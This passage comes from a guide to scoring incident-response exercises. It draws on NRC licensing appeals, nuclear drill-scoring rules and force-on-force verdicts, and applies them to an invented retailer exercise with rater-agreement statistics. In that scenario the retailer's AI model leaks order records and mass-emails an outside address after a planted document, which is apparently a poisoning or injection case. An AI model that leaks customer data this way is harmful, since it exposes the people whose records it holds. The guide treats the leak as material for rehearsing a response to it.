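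The second figure was an average of three rating factors. The first factor was finding and handling the right control, where the examiners had recorded three errors and given her the minimum score of 1. The panel struck out two of the errors. One ordinary error would have given her a 2, but the panel reclassified the remaining error, which involved a relief valve, as a failure in a "critical task" and deducted two points, so her score was still 1.

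The panel also counted the heat-exchanger error under two rating factors, although the examiners had counted each error under only one for every candidate in her class. The judges accepted that the commission's rules allowed either method, but they rejected changing the method for one candidate. A regional manager had defended the single count, saying it identified the weakness that retraining should address, while other regions routinely used two factors when both seemed relevant.

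| Treatment of Smith's errors | Scores on the three rating factors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's final grading | 1, 2, 2 | 1.66 |
| Without the double count | 1, 3, 2 | 1.99 |
| Without the critical task | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| Without either | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

Removing only the double count would have left her 0.01 short. These averages imply weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, presumably thirds rounded to add up to one. With exact thirds, the same three scores would have averaged 2.00, and she would have passed.

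A more basic objection to the critical-task label was that nobody had listed the relief valve as a critical task before the test. The commission's standards require planners to identify critical tasks in advance, and each task must have safety significance, a cue, a measurable sign of performance and feedback to the crew. The panel applied the label about six months after the test, and only for Smith. Her supervisor had lost a mark for giving an unclear order about the same valve in the same event, but his error still counted as an ordinary one, and he passed.

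The judges concluded that the examiners and the licensing branch had unduly influenced the panel. They also found that the examination team was biased, because two of its members had examined Smith the year before, when she failed the written paper. A regional manager had not substantiated the claim of bias in an earlier fairness review, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission submitted in evidence.

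The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panel had been changing some of its labels since its first draft. It initially classed the pump error under accuracy, then moved it to diagnosis in a later draft and added a failure to consult the crew, although the account of what Smith did had not changed. It first decided that a minor communication error didn't count as an error, then counted it, reversed that decision, and counted it again in the final report. An organisation reviewing an AI exercise can expect its labels to shift in similar ways. It should write down its rules for assigning causes before it knows who will pass, and apply any later change to every team.

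### Would the team have succeeded without the fault?

When reviewers find a fault in an exercise, they still have to decide whether it caused the team's poor result. They can use a counterfactual test, imagining the exercise with only that fault removed and asking whether a competent team would have succeeded and whether this team would have.

If even a competent team would have failed without the fault, there is another obstacle and the reviewers should keep looking. If both a competent team and the actual team would have succeeded without it, the fault caused the miss. The case is harder when a competent team would have succeeded but this one probably would not. The reviewers should then record a participant error only if the team's behaviour before the fault, or apart from it, shows one. Even a careless team cannot have ignored an alert it never received. Without evidence of an actual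 error, the reviewers have only a prediction that the team would have failed, so they can note their suspicion and test the team again.

The trial run provides evidence about what competent people can do, and other teams that faced the same scenario may provide more. Evidence about the team being graded is usually weaker. The best evidence is what the team did in the minutes around the fault, such as searching for the right log or asking the right person a question. Participants' later accounts of what they would have done are worth hearing, but they have an interest in the answer.

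The relief valve in Smith's case shows how such a test works. A pressure instrument failed and the valve opened when it should have stayed shut. Smith meant to close it but turned the switch the wrong way. A backup valve that should have closed automatically also failed, as the script required. Her supervisor shouted "Carla, shut that valve!" and she closed the relief valve. The panel assumed that without the shout she would have let the leak continue until the reactor shut down automatically.

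The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judges checked this against simulator data recorded about once a second. Pressure had fallen from about 2,235 psi to a low of 2,147 in roughly 25 seconds, and the automatic shutdown would have come at 1,960. The shout probably came after 15 seconds, though the examiners had reported 30. Smith had already noticed that the backup valve had failed and told a colleague, and she testified that she was about to close it by hand. The judges thought it more likely that she would have closed it well before a shutdown.

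A rough calculation supports them. At an average fall of 3.5 psi a second, pressure would have dropped to 1,960 psi about 78 seconds after the instrument failed. The backup valve could take up to 23 seconds to close, so she had to operate it within about 55 seconds of the failure, or 40 seconds of the shout. That seems ample for someone who already knew what was wrong, though the fall might not have stayed steady. The commission's staff had compared her error with one from 2005, but the candidate in that case failed to notice an open valve for another seven minutes, until a colleague pointed it out.

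The same episode shows that observers can miss errors. The examiners did not see Smith turn the switch the wrong way and learned of it only because she told them when they questioned her afterwards. Her answers also helped to establish the pump error and the flow-valve error. Questioning participants soon after an exercise is a good way to learn what they were thinking, but if honest answers lower their scores, later participants may be less forthcoming.

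The examiners also disagreed about what the supervisor had shouted. One noted that he had specifically ordered Smith to close the relief valve, while another recorded only "shut that valve". The judges relied on the supervisor's grade sheet, which both examiners had signed and which penalised him for not saying which valve he meant. Reviewers of a team exercise can compare participants' records in the same way. If two people are graded on the same instruction, an evaluator cannot fairly mark one down for giving it vaguely and the other for needing it to be precise.

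### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is a particular problem in exercises because evaluators know the ending before the exercise starts. An evaluator who has read that the retailer's assistant is leaking records will see the first odd complaint as an obvious sign of a leak, even though an analyst who gets several odd complaints every morning has good reason to be less sure.

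Reviewers can reduce the bias by making a timeline of only what the participants had seen when they made the decision. They can show it to several colleagues who know the systems but not the scenario, and ask each what they would do next. If several hesitate, the answer key was probably too demanding. The examiners in Smith's case wrote that "the opportunity of hindsight and deeper evaluation" had largely confirmed their original decision. More time can bring better evidence, such as the simulator data, but the judges found no record that anyone had considered the relief valve a critical task before Smith appealed.

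A good outcome can mislead reviewers too. Smith correctly ordered the standby pump to be started, and did so in time, but she also ordered an investigation into why it had not started automatically. The pressure had never fallen low enough to trigger an automatic start. The panel upheld the error under a rule that examiners should generally grade competence rather than consequences.

That rule makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether to license one person to handle many future emergencies. The retailer cares more about whether its team would have stopped the leak, so it may reasonably give credit for a correct action taken for a bad reason. It should still record the bad reason, because the same reasoning could lead to the wrong action next time.

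### Mixed causes and knock-on errors

Suppose an alert in an exercise omits the name of the affected account, the analyst doesn't ask for it, and the result is poor. The analyst would probably have succeeded if the alert had included the name or if they had asked for it. Reviewers should record both the incomplete alert and the analyst's failure to ask as causes, rather than choose between them.

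The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Suppose the alert never arrived, but the analyst had also left her desk for half an hour without arranging cover. She would still have missed the alert if it had arrived, and she would have had nothing to see if she had stayed at her desk. Testing each cause separately therefore suggests, wrongly, that neither made a difference. Reviewers who find two such causes should imagine removing both together, and then deal with each. The retailer can correct the analyst's absence because somebody observed it, but this miss doesn't show how she would have responded to the alert, because it never arrived.

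One error can also lead to others. In Smith's scenario, if nobody had closed either valve, the reactor would have shut down and the examiners could not have tested the crew on the later failures. The examiners could then have counted one mistake several times on a mark sheet. For each later miss, reviewers should ask whether an earlier event had already removed the cue or the means to act. If it had, they should record the miss as a consequence of that event, whether the original cause was a participant error or a fault in the exercise.

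A later failure counts as a separate error if participants received a new cue and still had time to act on it. For example, a team that misses a warning at 10:50 and then ignores a phone call with the same information at 11:05 has made two errors.

### The retailer's results

In the invented exercise, the reviewers traced all five misses and found a problem with one of the seven correct marks, decision 11.

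| Decision | What the key required | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cut off the assistant's access to order records by 10:00 | The 09:40 email arrived without the log extract | Scenario fault |
| 6 | Order a return to the previous model version unless this had already happened | Two controllers disagreed about whether it had | Control fault |
| 7 | Test the planted document on the restored version | The team did not know which version was running | Consequence of decision 6 |
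| 9 | Escalate an alert about suspicious emails from the assistant | The analyst opened the alert and closed it again | Participant error |
| 10 | Take the whole assistant offline | The team disabled only its email tool | Grading fault |
| 11 | Notify the data-protection regulator (marked correct) | A controller reminded the team to do it | Control fault |

The email for decision 4 arrived on time but without the extract, because a writer had corrected a typing error after the trial run and forgotten to attach the file again. An evaluator who checked only the mail log for delivery would have blamed the team. The trial team, which had the extract, cut off the access 11 minutes after opening it. The real team searched the system logs for unusual lookups at 09:44 and found none, because the writers had put the leak only in the extract. A competent team would have succeeded with the file, and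 this one probably would have too.

The planners had named the extract as the cue for containment, and the customer's first complaint, which concerned one address, could have had a more ordinary explanation. A strict evaluator could still object that the complaint should have been enough because the retailer's plan puts containment before investigation, and for a cautious team it might have been. If the retailer wants staff to cut off the access after a single complaint, it should write that into the plan and test it separately.

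Decision 6 depended on two phone calls. At 10:12 a controller playing the model's supplier told the team the previous version was back in place. At 10:15 another controller, playing the retailer's engineer, said nobody had started restoring it. The second was right, and the first had been reading an old copy of the script. The participants could not open the screen that showed the version number, and neither contact could send them proof.

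The reviewers then considered whether a competent team would have ordered the change anyway, to be safe. The team was right to wait, because a second order on this system would have installed an even older version with a known security problem. Ordering the change would have been a good answer on a system where repeating the order did no harm. Because the team waited, it had nothing to test for decision 7, and the reviewers recorded no separate error.

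The reviewers found no fault in the exercise that explained decision 9. At 10:50 the analyst's screen showed an alert that the assistant had sent 40 emails to one outside address in two minutes. No other inject contradicted it. Under the plan, she had to escalate such alerts within ten minutes. Her phone worked, no controller had spoken to her, and the system log matched the evaluator's notes. The confusion over the model version might have distracted her, but the team had given up on that question 20 minutes earlier.

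The reviewers still had to decide what kind of error it was. The nuclear examiners assessed competencies including diagnosis, use of procedures, operating controls, communication and directing others, which would suit an incident-response team fairly well. The analyst explained that she had taken the emails for a marketing campaign, so her error was one of diagnosis. If she had recognised the danger but told nobody, it would have been an error of communication, and she would have needed different training.

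At 11:05 the mail administrator phoned about the same emails. The call was a new cue, so decision 10 did not depend on the missed alert. The team disabled the assistant's email tool within four minutes. The team's plan allowed staff to disable a single tool if that stopped the harm, and the log showed no further emails. The writer of the answer key had considered only taking the whole assistant offline, which would also have left customers without a service they could safely use.

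If the reviewers had looked only at misses, they would have overlooked Decision 11. At 11:32 a controller playing the company's lawyer asked an unscripted question, whether anyone had told the regulator yet. Nobody had mentioned the regulator before then, and a participant began drafting the notice two minutes later. Smith's supervisor had also prompted her, but he was a member of her crew, he did not name the valve, and she was already dealing with the problem. The retailer's controller was on the exercise staff and named the action. The team might have remembered the regulator unprompted before the deadline, but the logs contain no evidence that it would have.

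## Scoring: what to count, what to exclude and when to declare no result

Once reviewers know what caused each poor mark, they have to decide how to treat it. If the exercise staff spoiled a decision, reviewers can count it as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. If the damage is bad enough, they can declare that the exercise has no result. In the retailer's case these choices move the score by up to 25 percentage points, so organisers should settle the rules before anyone sees the marks.

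The most detailed published rules seem to be for US nuclear power stations. One set covers individual decisions in emergency drills, and another covers verdicts on whole security exercises. Neither was written for AI, so applying them to AI exercises is an inference.

### The nuclear drill score

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge emergency exercises partly by a scoring guide called NEI 99-02, which the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), produces jointly with the NRC. Stations use the guide to score themselves and report the figures every quarter.

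The rules below come from the seventh revision of NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, an eighth revision replaced it on 1 January 2025 and incorporates the answers to disputed questions that the NRC had approved by November 2024. The drill score remains in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators*, which took effect the same day, but some details have probably changed. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* list several questions about the score as part of the new revision, including how to credit automated notifications.

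The score covers three kinds of action that a crew must take: classifying the emergency at one of four levels, notifying state or local authorities and, in the most serious cases, recommending protective measures such as evacuation. Each occasion for one of these actions is an "opportunity", and the crew succeeds if it acts accurately and on time.

Score = 100 × successes in the last eight quarters ÷ opportunities in the last eight quarters

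A score of 90 per cent or more puts a station in the green band. A score from 70 per cent to just under 90 per cent puts it in the white band, and anything lower puts it in the yellow. A station that drops out of green may get more inspections.

The time limit for each action is 15 minutes. For a classification, the clock starts when operators have indications that the plant has crossed an emergency threshold, not when the underlying fault begins. NEI warns that the 15 minutes are not a grace period for repairing the plant to avoid declaring an emergency. An AI exercise needs a similar warning, or a team might expect credit for fixing the assistant within the time limit without reporting the incident.

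In the guide's worked example, a station has 75 successes from 84 opportunities, or 89.3 per cent, and narrowly misses green. Four of the nine misses come from a single quarter, in which the station had 8 successes out of 12. With 11 out of 12 in that quarter, it would have scored 92.9 per cent. Adding up two years of drills makes the score steadier, but a bad quarter then affects it for two years. A company that holds one AI exercise a year would have only two exercises to add up.

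### Naming the opportunities in advance

Stations must count real emergencies and formally evaluated exercises. They may also count other drills if they name them beforehand. Before a drill, a station may choose to exclude some opportunities, such as a recommendation to protect people more than ten miles away, because crews have to improvise it. It cannot remove an opportunity afterwards on the grounds that the crew did badly.

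A station could abuse this freedom by counting only easy drills. One safeguard is a second score, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or real emergency in the last eight quarters. For staff whose jobs include any of the three graded actions, the station can claim credit for participation only if the results also go into the drill score. The retailer could apply the same principle by counting the marks from any exercise that it tells its board fulfilled the annual duty to rehearse.

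A station could also improve its score by choosing when to report results. If its training cycle runs past the end of a quarter, it may report the results in the next quarter, but it must do so every time. The NRC said in a 1999 answer that inspectors would check that stations weren't choosing the quarter to suit their figures.

### Marking what participants were shown

Exercises don't always follow the script. A cautious manager may declare an emergency early, or the simulated accident may develop in a way the writers didn't expect. Evaluators then have to decide whether the classification was right under the station's approved plan, given the event as the participants saw it. They also record their reasons for NRC inspectors to review.

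If a crew correctly declares an unanticipated emergency, the station may count a success, but it should also record a fault in the scenario or its development. If the crew misses such an emergency, the station counts a failure. Scoring unanticipated emergencies fits poorly with the rule about naming opportunities in advance, but it stops a station from ignoring an emergency in its own simulator just because nobody planned it. A crew that declares an emergency when the plant has crossed no threshold also fails the classification, and evaluators grade the notification that follows separately.

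The guide also has a narrow rule about missing information. It applies when a station discovers, more than 15 minutes late, that a condition crossed an emergency threshold and has since cleared without anyone declaring an emergency. The station does not evaluate the event if the operators had no indication of the condition, but the operators failed if they had an indication and overlooked it. The NRC adds that reviewers should allow time for necessary calculations and checks when they decide whether the indication was available.

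This rule seems to have been written mainly for real events, but it is reasonable to extend it to an alert that exercise staff forgot to send.

Unclear instructions caused a different problem in 2004, when a station ran 12 control-room crews through the same drill, which involved a bomb in its first reactor unit. Every crew classified the emergency correctly at each stage. But the notification form asked which unit was affected, and in the first message ten crews marked both units while two marked only the first. By the third message, seven marked both and five marked only the first. The station had never told crews which answer it wanted, so it accepted both. An NRC inspector questioned this, and in 2006 the NRC answered that the lack of clear expectations was a weakness in the programme, not in the crews' performance. The station could keep the scores unless a crew had left part of the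 form blank.

That answer comes close to separating a plan fault from a participant error, but it is not a permanent excuse. The NRC had earlier made one-time exceptions for crews at two stations who were unsure whether to mark a training form "drill" or "actual". From the second quarter of 2004, it required every station to set a policy and follow it.

### Prompts from a controller

In a 2005 drill at the Vogtle nuclear station, a shift manager and a supervisor were debating whether the plant had crossed an emergency threshold. Nine minutes after it had, a controller asked, "Is the plant stable?" The shift manager acknowledged the question and declared an alert. The station concluded that the controller might have interfered with the decision, so there was no opportunity to count. The NRC disagreed and told stations to count any such decision as a failure.

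This seems harsh on the crew, who had six minutes left and might have declared the alert without help. In the terms used for the retailer's exercise, the cause was a control fault. But the NRC's answer makes sense for a score that stations calculate themselves. If a prompt removed the decision from the count, a controller could keep a struggling crew from being marked as failing by asking a question in the fourteenth minute.

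An organisation can keep the strict mark and still record the correct cause. The score then shows what the team demonstrated without help, and the record of causes shows that the controller needs retraining. Excluding the decision would be fairer to the team, and is probably safe if the controllers have no stake in the team's score.

Controllers sometimes have to prompt a team because the rest of the exercise depends on a decision it hasn't made. They should wait until the deadline for that decision has passed if they can. By then the team has already failed the decision, so the prompt doesn't lower its score and lets it attempt the later ones.

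### Counting one error once

A general emergency, the most serious of the four levels, normally creates four opportunities: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, working out a protective recommendation and passing that on. Under the guide, a late classification counts as one failure, whereas the crew would fail all four if evaluators held the delay against every later step.

The NRC applied this in several disputes. In one, a manager failed to recognise a general emergency from the plant's condition, then declared it after a radiation release and did everything else correctly. The NRC scored this as three successes out of four. The later declaration did not count as a second chance at classification, because it wasn't the timely one the scenario called for. In another drill, a crew named the wrong area in its protective recommendation, then passed the recommendation on promptly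 and exactly as approved. This also scored three out of four, because the person who passed it on had done that job properly. A third crew wrote the wrong declaration time on four follow-up messages. The NRC counted this as one failure, but would have counted the same mistake again in a later exercise.

These results help decide whom to train, but they can make a crew look better than it performed. A score of 75 per cent sounds respectable, but the team that earned it was late to recognise the worst kind of accident. An organisation that wants to know whether its customers would have been protected should report that outcome beside the score. For the retailer, this could be the number of order records exposed before the team stopped the leak.

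### Serious and trivial errors

All opportunities carry equal weight in the drill score, so misjudging a minor event lowers it as much as misjudging a general emergency. The working group that designed the score considered giving serious emergencies more weight. NEI advised that this would complicate the calculation unnecessarily and make it inconsistent with other scores, and the NRC agreed in 1999.

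The industry later objected to a similar equal weighting of entries within the notification form. Under the seventh revision, an error in any of about ten listed entries fails the whole notification, except for small mistakes about the wind that would not lead to a wrong recommendation. NEI (2018) argued that some entries matter much less than others because the authorities don't need them to decide whether to evacuate. For example, a wrong code number for the event may make no difference if officials act on the words "general emergency".

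NEI proposed limiting which entries counted toward accuracy, without assigning them weights. Every station would still check some entries, including the level of emergency, the protective recommendation, whether a release was under way and the time of declaration. Stations would check others, such as the code number, the date and the wind, only if the local authorities needed them to make a decision. Each station would have to ask those authorities which entries they needed and record the answer. It would still have to correct errors in the unscored entries.

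The NRC lists a 2019 question titled "EP DEP Whitepaper" ("EP" is emergency preparedness and "DEP" is the drill score) among those incorporated in the eighth revision. This suggests that it accepted the proposal, perhaps with amendments.

Asking the recipient which errors matter is a good test for AI exercises too. The data-protection regulator will hardly care if the retailer's team gets the internal ticket number wrong in its notification, but may respond quite differently if the team reports 21 affected customers when there are 214. The retailer should find out which details matter before the exercise, because afterwards it will be tempted to call every error trivial.

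### Verdicts on a whole exercise

A percentage is a poor summary when a team has one main job. In a force-on-force inspection, a mock attack force tries to reach and pretend to destroy equipment that keeps a nuclear reactor safe. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, every nuclear power station has one every three years. The station's usual guards stay on duty while a second security force fights the attackers with simulated weapons.

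The attackers go after a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025) allows three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Required follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The defenders protected the target set in accordance with their procedures and the regulations | No repeat visit |
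| Ineffective | The attackers disabled the whole target set in simulation | A review of the station's corrective measures and a new exercise run by the NRC |
| Indeterminate | Anomalies skewed the results so badly that inspectors cannot determine the outcome | One of three actions, depending on what the inspectors learned |

After an indeterminate exercise, the choice of action depends largely on how much the inspectors could still observe.

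| What the exercise produced | Usual follow-up |
|---|---|
| No usable observations | A new exercise run by the NRC |
| Usable observations, but several problems with the defenders' performance or significant problems with controllers | The NRC observes and assesses an exercise run by the station |
| Usable observations, with problems limited to individual defenders or to one or more controllers | A review of the station's corrective measures |

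The NRC leaves it to the inspection team, with input from managers, to judge whether a controller problem is "significant". Even when the verdict is indeterminate, inspectors evaluate any specific deficiencies they saw through the ordinary security process, which can lead to tougher enforcement.

If the defenders stop the attackers with methods that neither the station's strategy nor its training anticipated, the inspection gives no verdict, even though the station won. Drill scoring is more lenient toward crews that depart from the script, probably because it tests whether a decision was right, whereas the inspection tests whether the station's strategy works. Suppose one of the retailer's engineers stopped the leak with a private script on her own laptop. The customers would be safe, but the retailer would not know whether its plan works when she is off duty.

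The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* counts 34 such exercises between 2006 and 2018.

| Years | Indeterminate exercises | Causes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 17 | Insufficient exercise control, safety or administrative pauses and, in 2006, extreme malfunctions of the simulation systems |
| 2010–2011 | 6 | Artificial features of the drill, poor control and, in 2010, responders' actions and concerns for participants' safety |
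| 2012–2013 | 4 | Poor training and performance of the station's controllers |
| 2014 | 1 | A defender's planned and practised position was missing from the written strategy |
| 2015 | 4 | Unanticipated practices, use of force inconsistent with the strategy, and problems with exercise control |
| 2016–2018 | 2 | Controller failures in 2016, and artificial features and poor control in 2018 (none in 2017) |

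Problems with exercise control or controllers appear in every year that had an indeterminate exercise, except 2014. The NRC groups the causes by year, so readers can't tell how many exercises each one spoiled. The analysis also omits the total number of exercises, so readers can't calculate how often an exercise is indeterminate. The fall after 2010 may be due to better control, but the table isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

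### One exercise instead of two

The NRC's 2025 rules, in force since January 2026, cut the number of exercises it conducts in each inspection from two to one. When there were two, inspectors could still learn something from one if a control failure spoiled the other. Now a spoiled exercise may leave them unable to judge the station's defences.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of exercises are indeterminate. With one exercise, an inspection has a 5 per cent chance of ending without a verdict. With two independent exercises, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). The real reduction is probably smaller, because the same poorly trained controllers could spoil both exercises.

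The follow-up rules only partly close this gap. The NRC requires a new exercise of its own only when the first one produced no usable data. In other cases, it may review the corrective measures instead, and the station could then go without a clear verdict until its next inspection.

Most companies that rehearse AI incidents probably also run one big exercise a year. They can reduce the risk by splitting the day into two shorter scenarios with separate injects and, if possible, different controllers. A missing attachment in the morning would then not invalidate the afternoon's results.

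### The retailer's score

The retailer's reviewers have already traced the causes, and can now apply the nuclear rules to the six disputed decisions.

| Decision | Cause | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Cut off access to order records | Scenario fault | Exclude | The log extract never reached the team |
| 6. Return to the previous model version | Control fault | Exclude | Two controllers disagreed, and the team could not find out who was right |
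| 7. Test the restored version | Consequence of decision 6 | Exclude | The team had no known version to test |
| 9. Escalate the email alert | Participant error | Failure | The analyst had the alert and the means to act |
| 10. Take the assistant offline | Grading fault | Success | The team's narrower fix was right under its own plan |
| 11. Notify the regulator | Control fault | Failure | A controller prompted the team |

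The other six decisions were correct from the start. With decision 10 added, the team has seven successes out of nine, or 78 per cent.

Reviewers could dispute some of these treatments. They could give the team credit for decision 6 because it was right to wait when the controllers contradicted each other, which would make the score 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. But waiting doesn't show that the team would have ordered the change if it had known the truth. If the reviewers instead rejected the strict rule on prompts and excluded decision 11, the score would be 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent.

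The retailer can show how much the score depends on the exclusions by calculating the worst and best cases. The score is 7 out of 12 (58 per cent) if the team would have failed all three excluded decisions, and 10 out of 12 (83 per cent) if it would have passed them all. The worst case equals the original score, but counts decision 10 as a success instead of decision 11.

These bounds help to decide when to declare no result. If the retailer had set a pass mark of 75 per cent, the team would have passed on its adjusted score of 78 per cent but failed in the worst case. The verdict would be indeterminate, because it depends on decisions that the exercise did not test. The team would have failed even in the best case if the pass mark had been 90 per cent, and passed even in the worst case if it had been 50 per cent.

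A percentage also doesn't show which decisions are missing. Decisions 4, 6 and 7 were about cutting off access to the order records and restoring a safe version of the model. Without them, the score provides very little evidence of whether this team can contain a data leak, and testing that was probably the main reason for the exercise. The retailer could name a few essential decisions in advance and declare no overall result if a fault spoils any of them.

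Nine decisions are also a small sample. Even if the exercise had been flawless, a team that usually gets 60 per cent of such decisions right could easily have got seven out of nine. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty and works fairly well for small samples. For a success rate *p* in *n* decisions, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

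For 7 successes out of 9, the Wilson interval is about 45 to 94 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an upper limit of 105 per cent. For the nuclear station with 75 successes out of 84, the Wilson interval is about 81 to 94 per cent. Even two years of drills are therefore not enough to show whether the station's underlying success rate is above 90 per cent.

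The Wilson interval assumes the decisions are independent, but in one exercise they rarely are. The same tired analyst may handle several alerts, and a team that misunderstands the incident early on may get several later decisions wrong. If the average correlation between decisions were 0.2 (an invented but modest figure), nine decisions would carry about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.2), or roughly 3.5, independent ones. The interval would widen to about 30 to 97 per cent.

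The bounds of 58 and 83 per cent are the lowest and highest scores possible on the day, depending on how the three spoiled decisions would have gone. The interval reflects how much the score might vary across similar exercises, but doesn't account for a badly chosen set of decisions or a biased reviewer. A report to the retailer's managers should give both, along with the number of exclusions. It should also list the individual findings, because the analyst's mistake with the email alert is worth correcting even if the exercise has no result.

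### Who should approve an exclusion

Exclusions are easy to abuse. If the retailer's team persuaded the reviewers to exclude all five of the original misses, it would score seven out of seven.

Honest reviewers can also inflate a score if they look for flaws only where the team did badly. Suppose a team gets 70 out of 100 decisions right, and a fifth of both the right and the wrong decisions have a flaw that justifies exclusion. Reviewers who check every decision exclude 14 successes and 6 failures, and the score stays at 70 per cent (56 out of 80). If they check only the failures, the score rises to 74 per cent (70 out of 94). Reviewers should therefore check successes the same way, as the retailer's reviewers did when they found the prompt behind decision 11.

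The person who approves exclusions should have no stake in the outcome. The head of the response team will want to find faults in the exercise, and the scenario's author will want to deny them. At the retailer, an internal auditor could decide, with technical advice from someone who knows the systems. A small company might ask a peer at another firm.

The auditor should see the evidence for each proposed exclusion before anyone calculates the adjusted score, and should record the reason for accepting or rejecting each one. The evidence should show that a specific fault removed the cue or the means to act, or otherwise made a fair mark impossible. A general complaint that the scenario felt unrealistic isn't enough. The retailer could also set a limit in advance, such as giving no overall result if the auditor excludes more than a quarter of the decisions, which would allow at most three exclusions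 out of 12, though any such figure is a judgement.

Nuclear stations calculate their own drill scores, so they have an obvious reason to be lenient. NRC inspectors check the scores, and the regulator formally calls any difference between what a station should have reported and what it did report a "PI discrepancy" (NRC, 2019). The NRC does not always rule against the station. It refused Vogtle's request to drop the prompted decision, but it let the other station keep its marks for the 12 crews with unclear instructions.

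Approved answers to such disputes become part of the guide, so every station has to follow them. A company can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping a list of its past rulings. If the retailer counts a prompted decision as a failure this year, when the team did poorly overall, it should do so next year as well, even if the team would otherwise pass.

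## Checking the graders and comparing teams

The retailer's adjusted score of 78 per cent comes from one set of marks in one scenario. Other evaluators might have marked the same actions differently, and the same team might have coped better with another incident. This hardly matters if the retailer only wants to fix what went wrong in the exercise, but it matters a great deal if the retailer wants to rank its teams or tell its board that a team has improved since last year.

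### Agreement between two evaluators

The simplest check is to have two evaluators mark the same decisions without conferring. Suppose evaluators A and B both mark the same 40 decisions made by several of the retailer's teams (the figures are invented).

| | B marks correct | B marks missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks correct | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A marks missed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

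They agree on 32 decisions, or 80 per cent. But A marks 75 per cent of decisions correct and B marks 65 per cent correct, so they would often agree even if they handed out those marks at random. Both would mark a decision correct 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75 per cent of the time and missed 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75 per cent of the time, which makes 57.5 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

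Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so A and B achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) treats values around 0.6 as acceptable for the ambiguous task of classifying the kind of thinking an email demands. Marking whether a team revoked a database key should be easier, so 0.53 would be a poor result for the retailer.

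Evaluator A was the more generous marker in six of the eight disagreements, but this is weak evidence that A is more lenient than B. If a coin toss had settled each one, a split at least that uneven would occur 29 per cent of the time. Comparing the eight decisions with the system logs would be more useful. If most of them depend on messages in a chat channel that only A was following, B needs access to the channel, and neither evaluator needs to change how strictly they mark.

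Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every mark is the same. If A and B agreed that 32 of 40 decisions were correct, and each marked a different four of the other eight as misses, they would agree 80 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be 82 per cent, so kappa would be about −0.11. Organisers should therefore publish the whole table along with the statistic.

More seriously, two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. With the retailer's faulty key for decision 10, two careful evaluators would both have recorded a miss for a team that rightly disabled the email tool. Suppose five of the eight shared misses in the table are like this. After the key is corrected, the evaluators share 29 correct marks and 3 misses. They still agree on 80 per cent of decisions, but they look less reliable than they did with the wrong key, because kappa falls from 0.53 to 0.32. Misses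 are now rarer, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

A cue that never arrived would have the same effect, since both evaluators would see the team do nothing. Finding such errors requires someone who doesn't depend on the key, such as an engineer who grades a sample of decisions from the logs before reading the key.

### What evaluators write down

Public-health agencies have spent longer than AI companies designing forms for evaluators. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) drew on more than 70 exercises they had designed and evaluated, interviews with 31 evaluators and a meeting of 61 practitioners. They concluded that an evaluation form needs a checklist of whether each task happened, a scale for how well the team did it, and open questions about causes. The scale is also useful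 for catching a bad answer key. If an evaluator ticks "missed" but gives the team nine out of ten for handling the problem, the key should be checked.

Savoia and colleagues also noticed that evaluators watch individuals but draw conclusions about an organisation, a mismatch that AI exercises are likely to share. If one analyst fails to escalate an alert one morning, evaluators need evidence from other shifts and other analysts before they can draw a conclusion about the retailer. Their practitioners also warned that decisions change when senior people don't attend, so a team that plays without its director may look faster or more timid than it really is.

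Other tools assess the exercise itself. *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness* (Shugarman, Eiseman et al., 2005) applied 14 criteria to the design of public-health exercises. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* (Sheikhbardsiri, Nekoei-Moghadam et al., 2022) describes a tool for the design stage, based on interviews with 25 health professionals and a literature review. A separate score for the exercise could give early warning that the team's score is unsafe to use, but it wouldn't identify which decision was at fault.

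The form should also record who filled it in. *Translation and validation of the TEAM-NL instrument for assessing interprofessional team performance* reports on resuscitation training in which different instructors rated two different scenarios and nobody recorded which instructor gave which ratings. The researchers therefore could not attribute the change in scores between scenarios to learning alone, and no later analysis could separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the raters.

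### Team, scenario or evaluator

Kappa concerns only the evaluators. Generalizability theory, a statistical method, splits the variation in scores among several sources at once, while older methods put all measurement error into a single term (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). For exercises, the sources would be these.

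| Source of variation | What it would look like at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Team | One team does better in every scenario, whoever marks it |
| Scenario | Every team scores lower when restoring a model than when containing a leak |
| Evaluator | One evaluator gives everybody lower marks |
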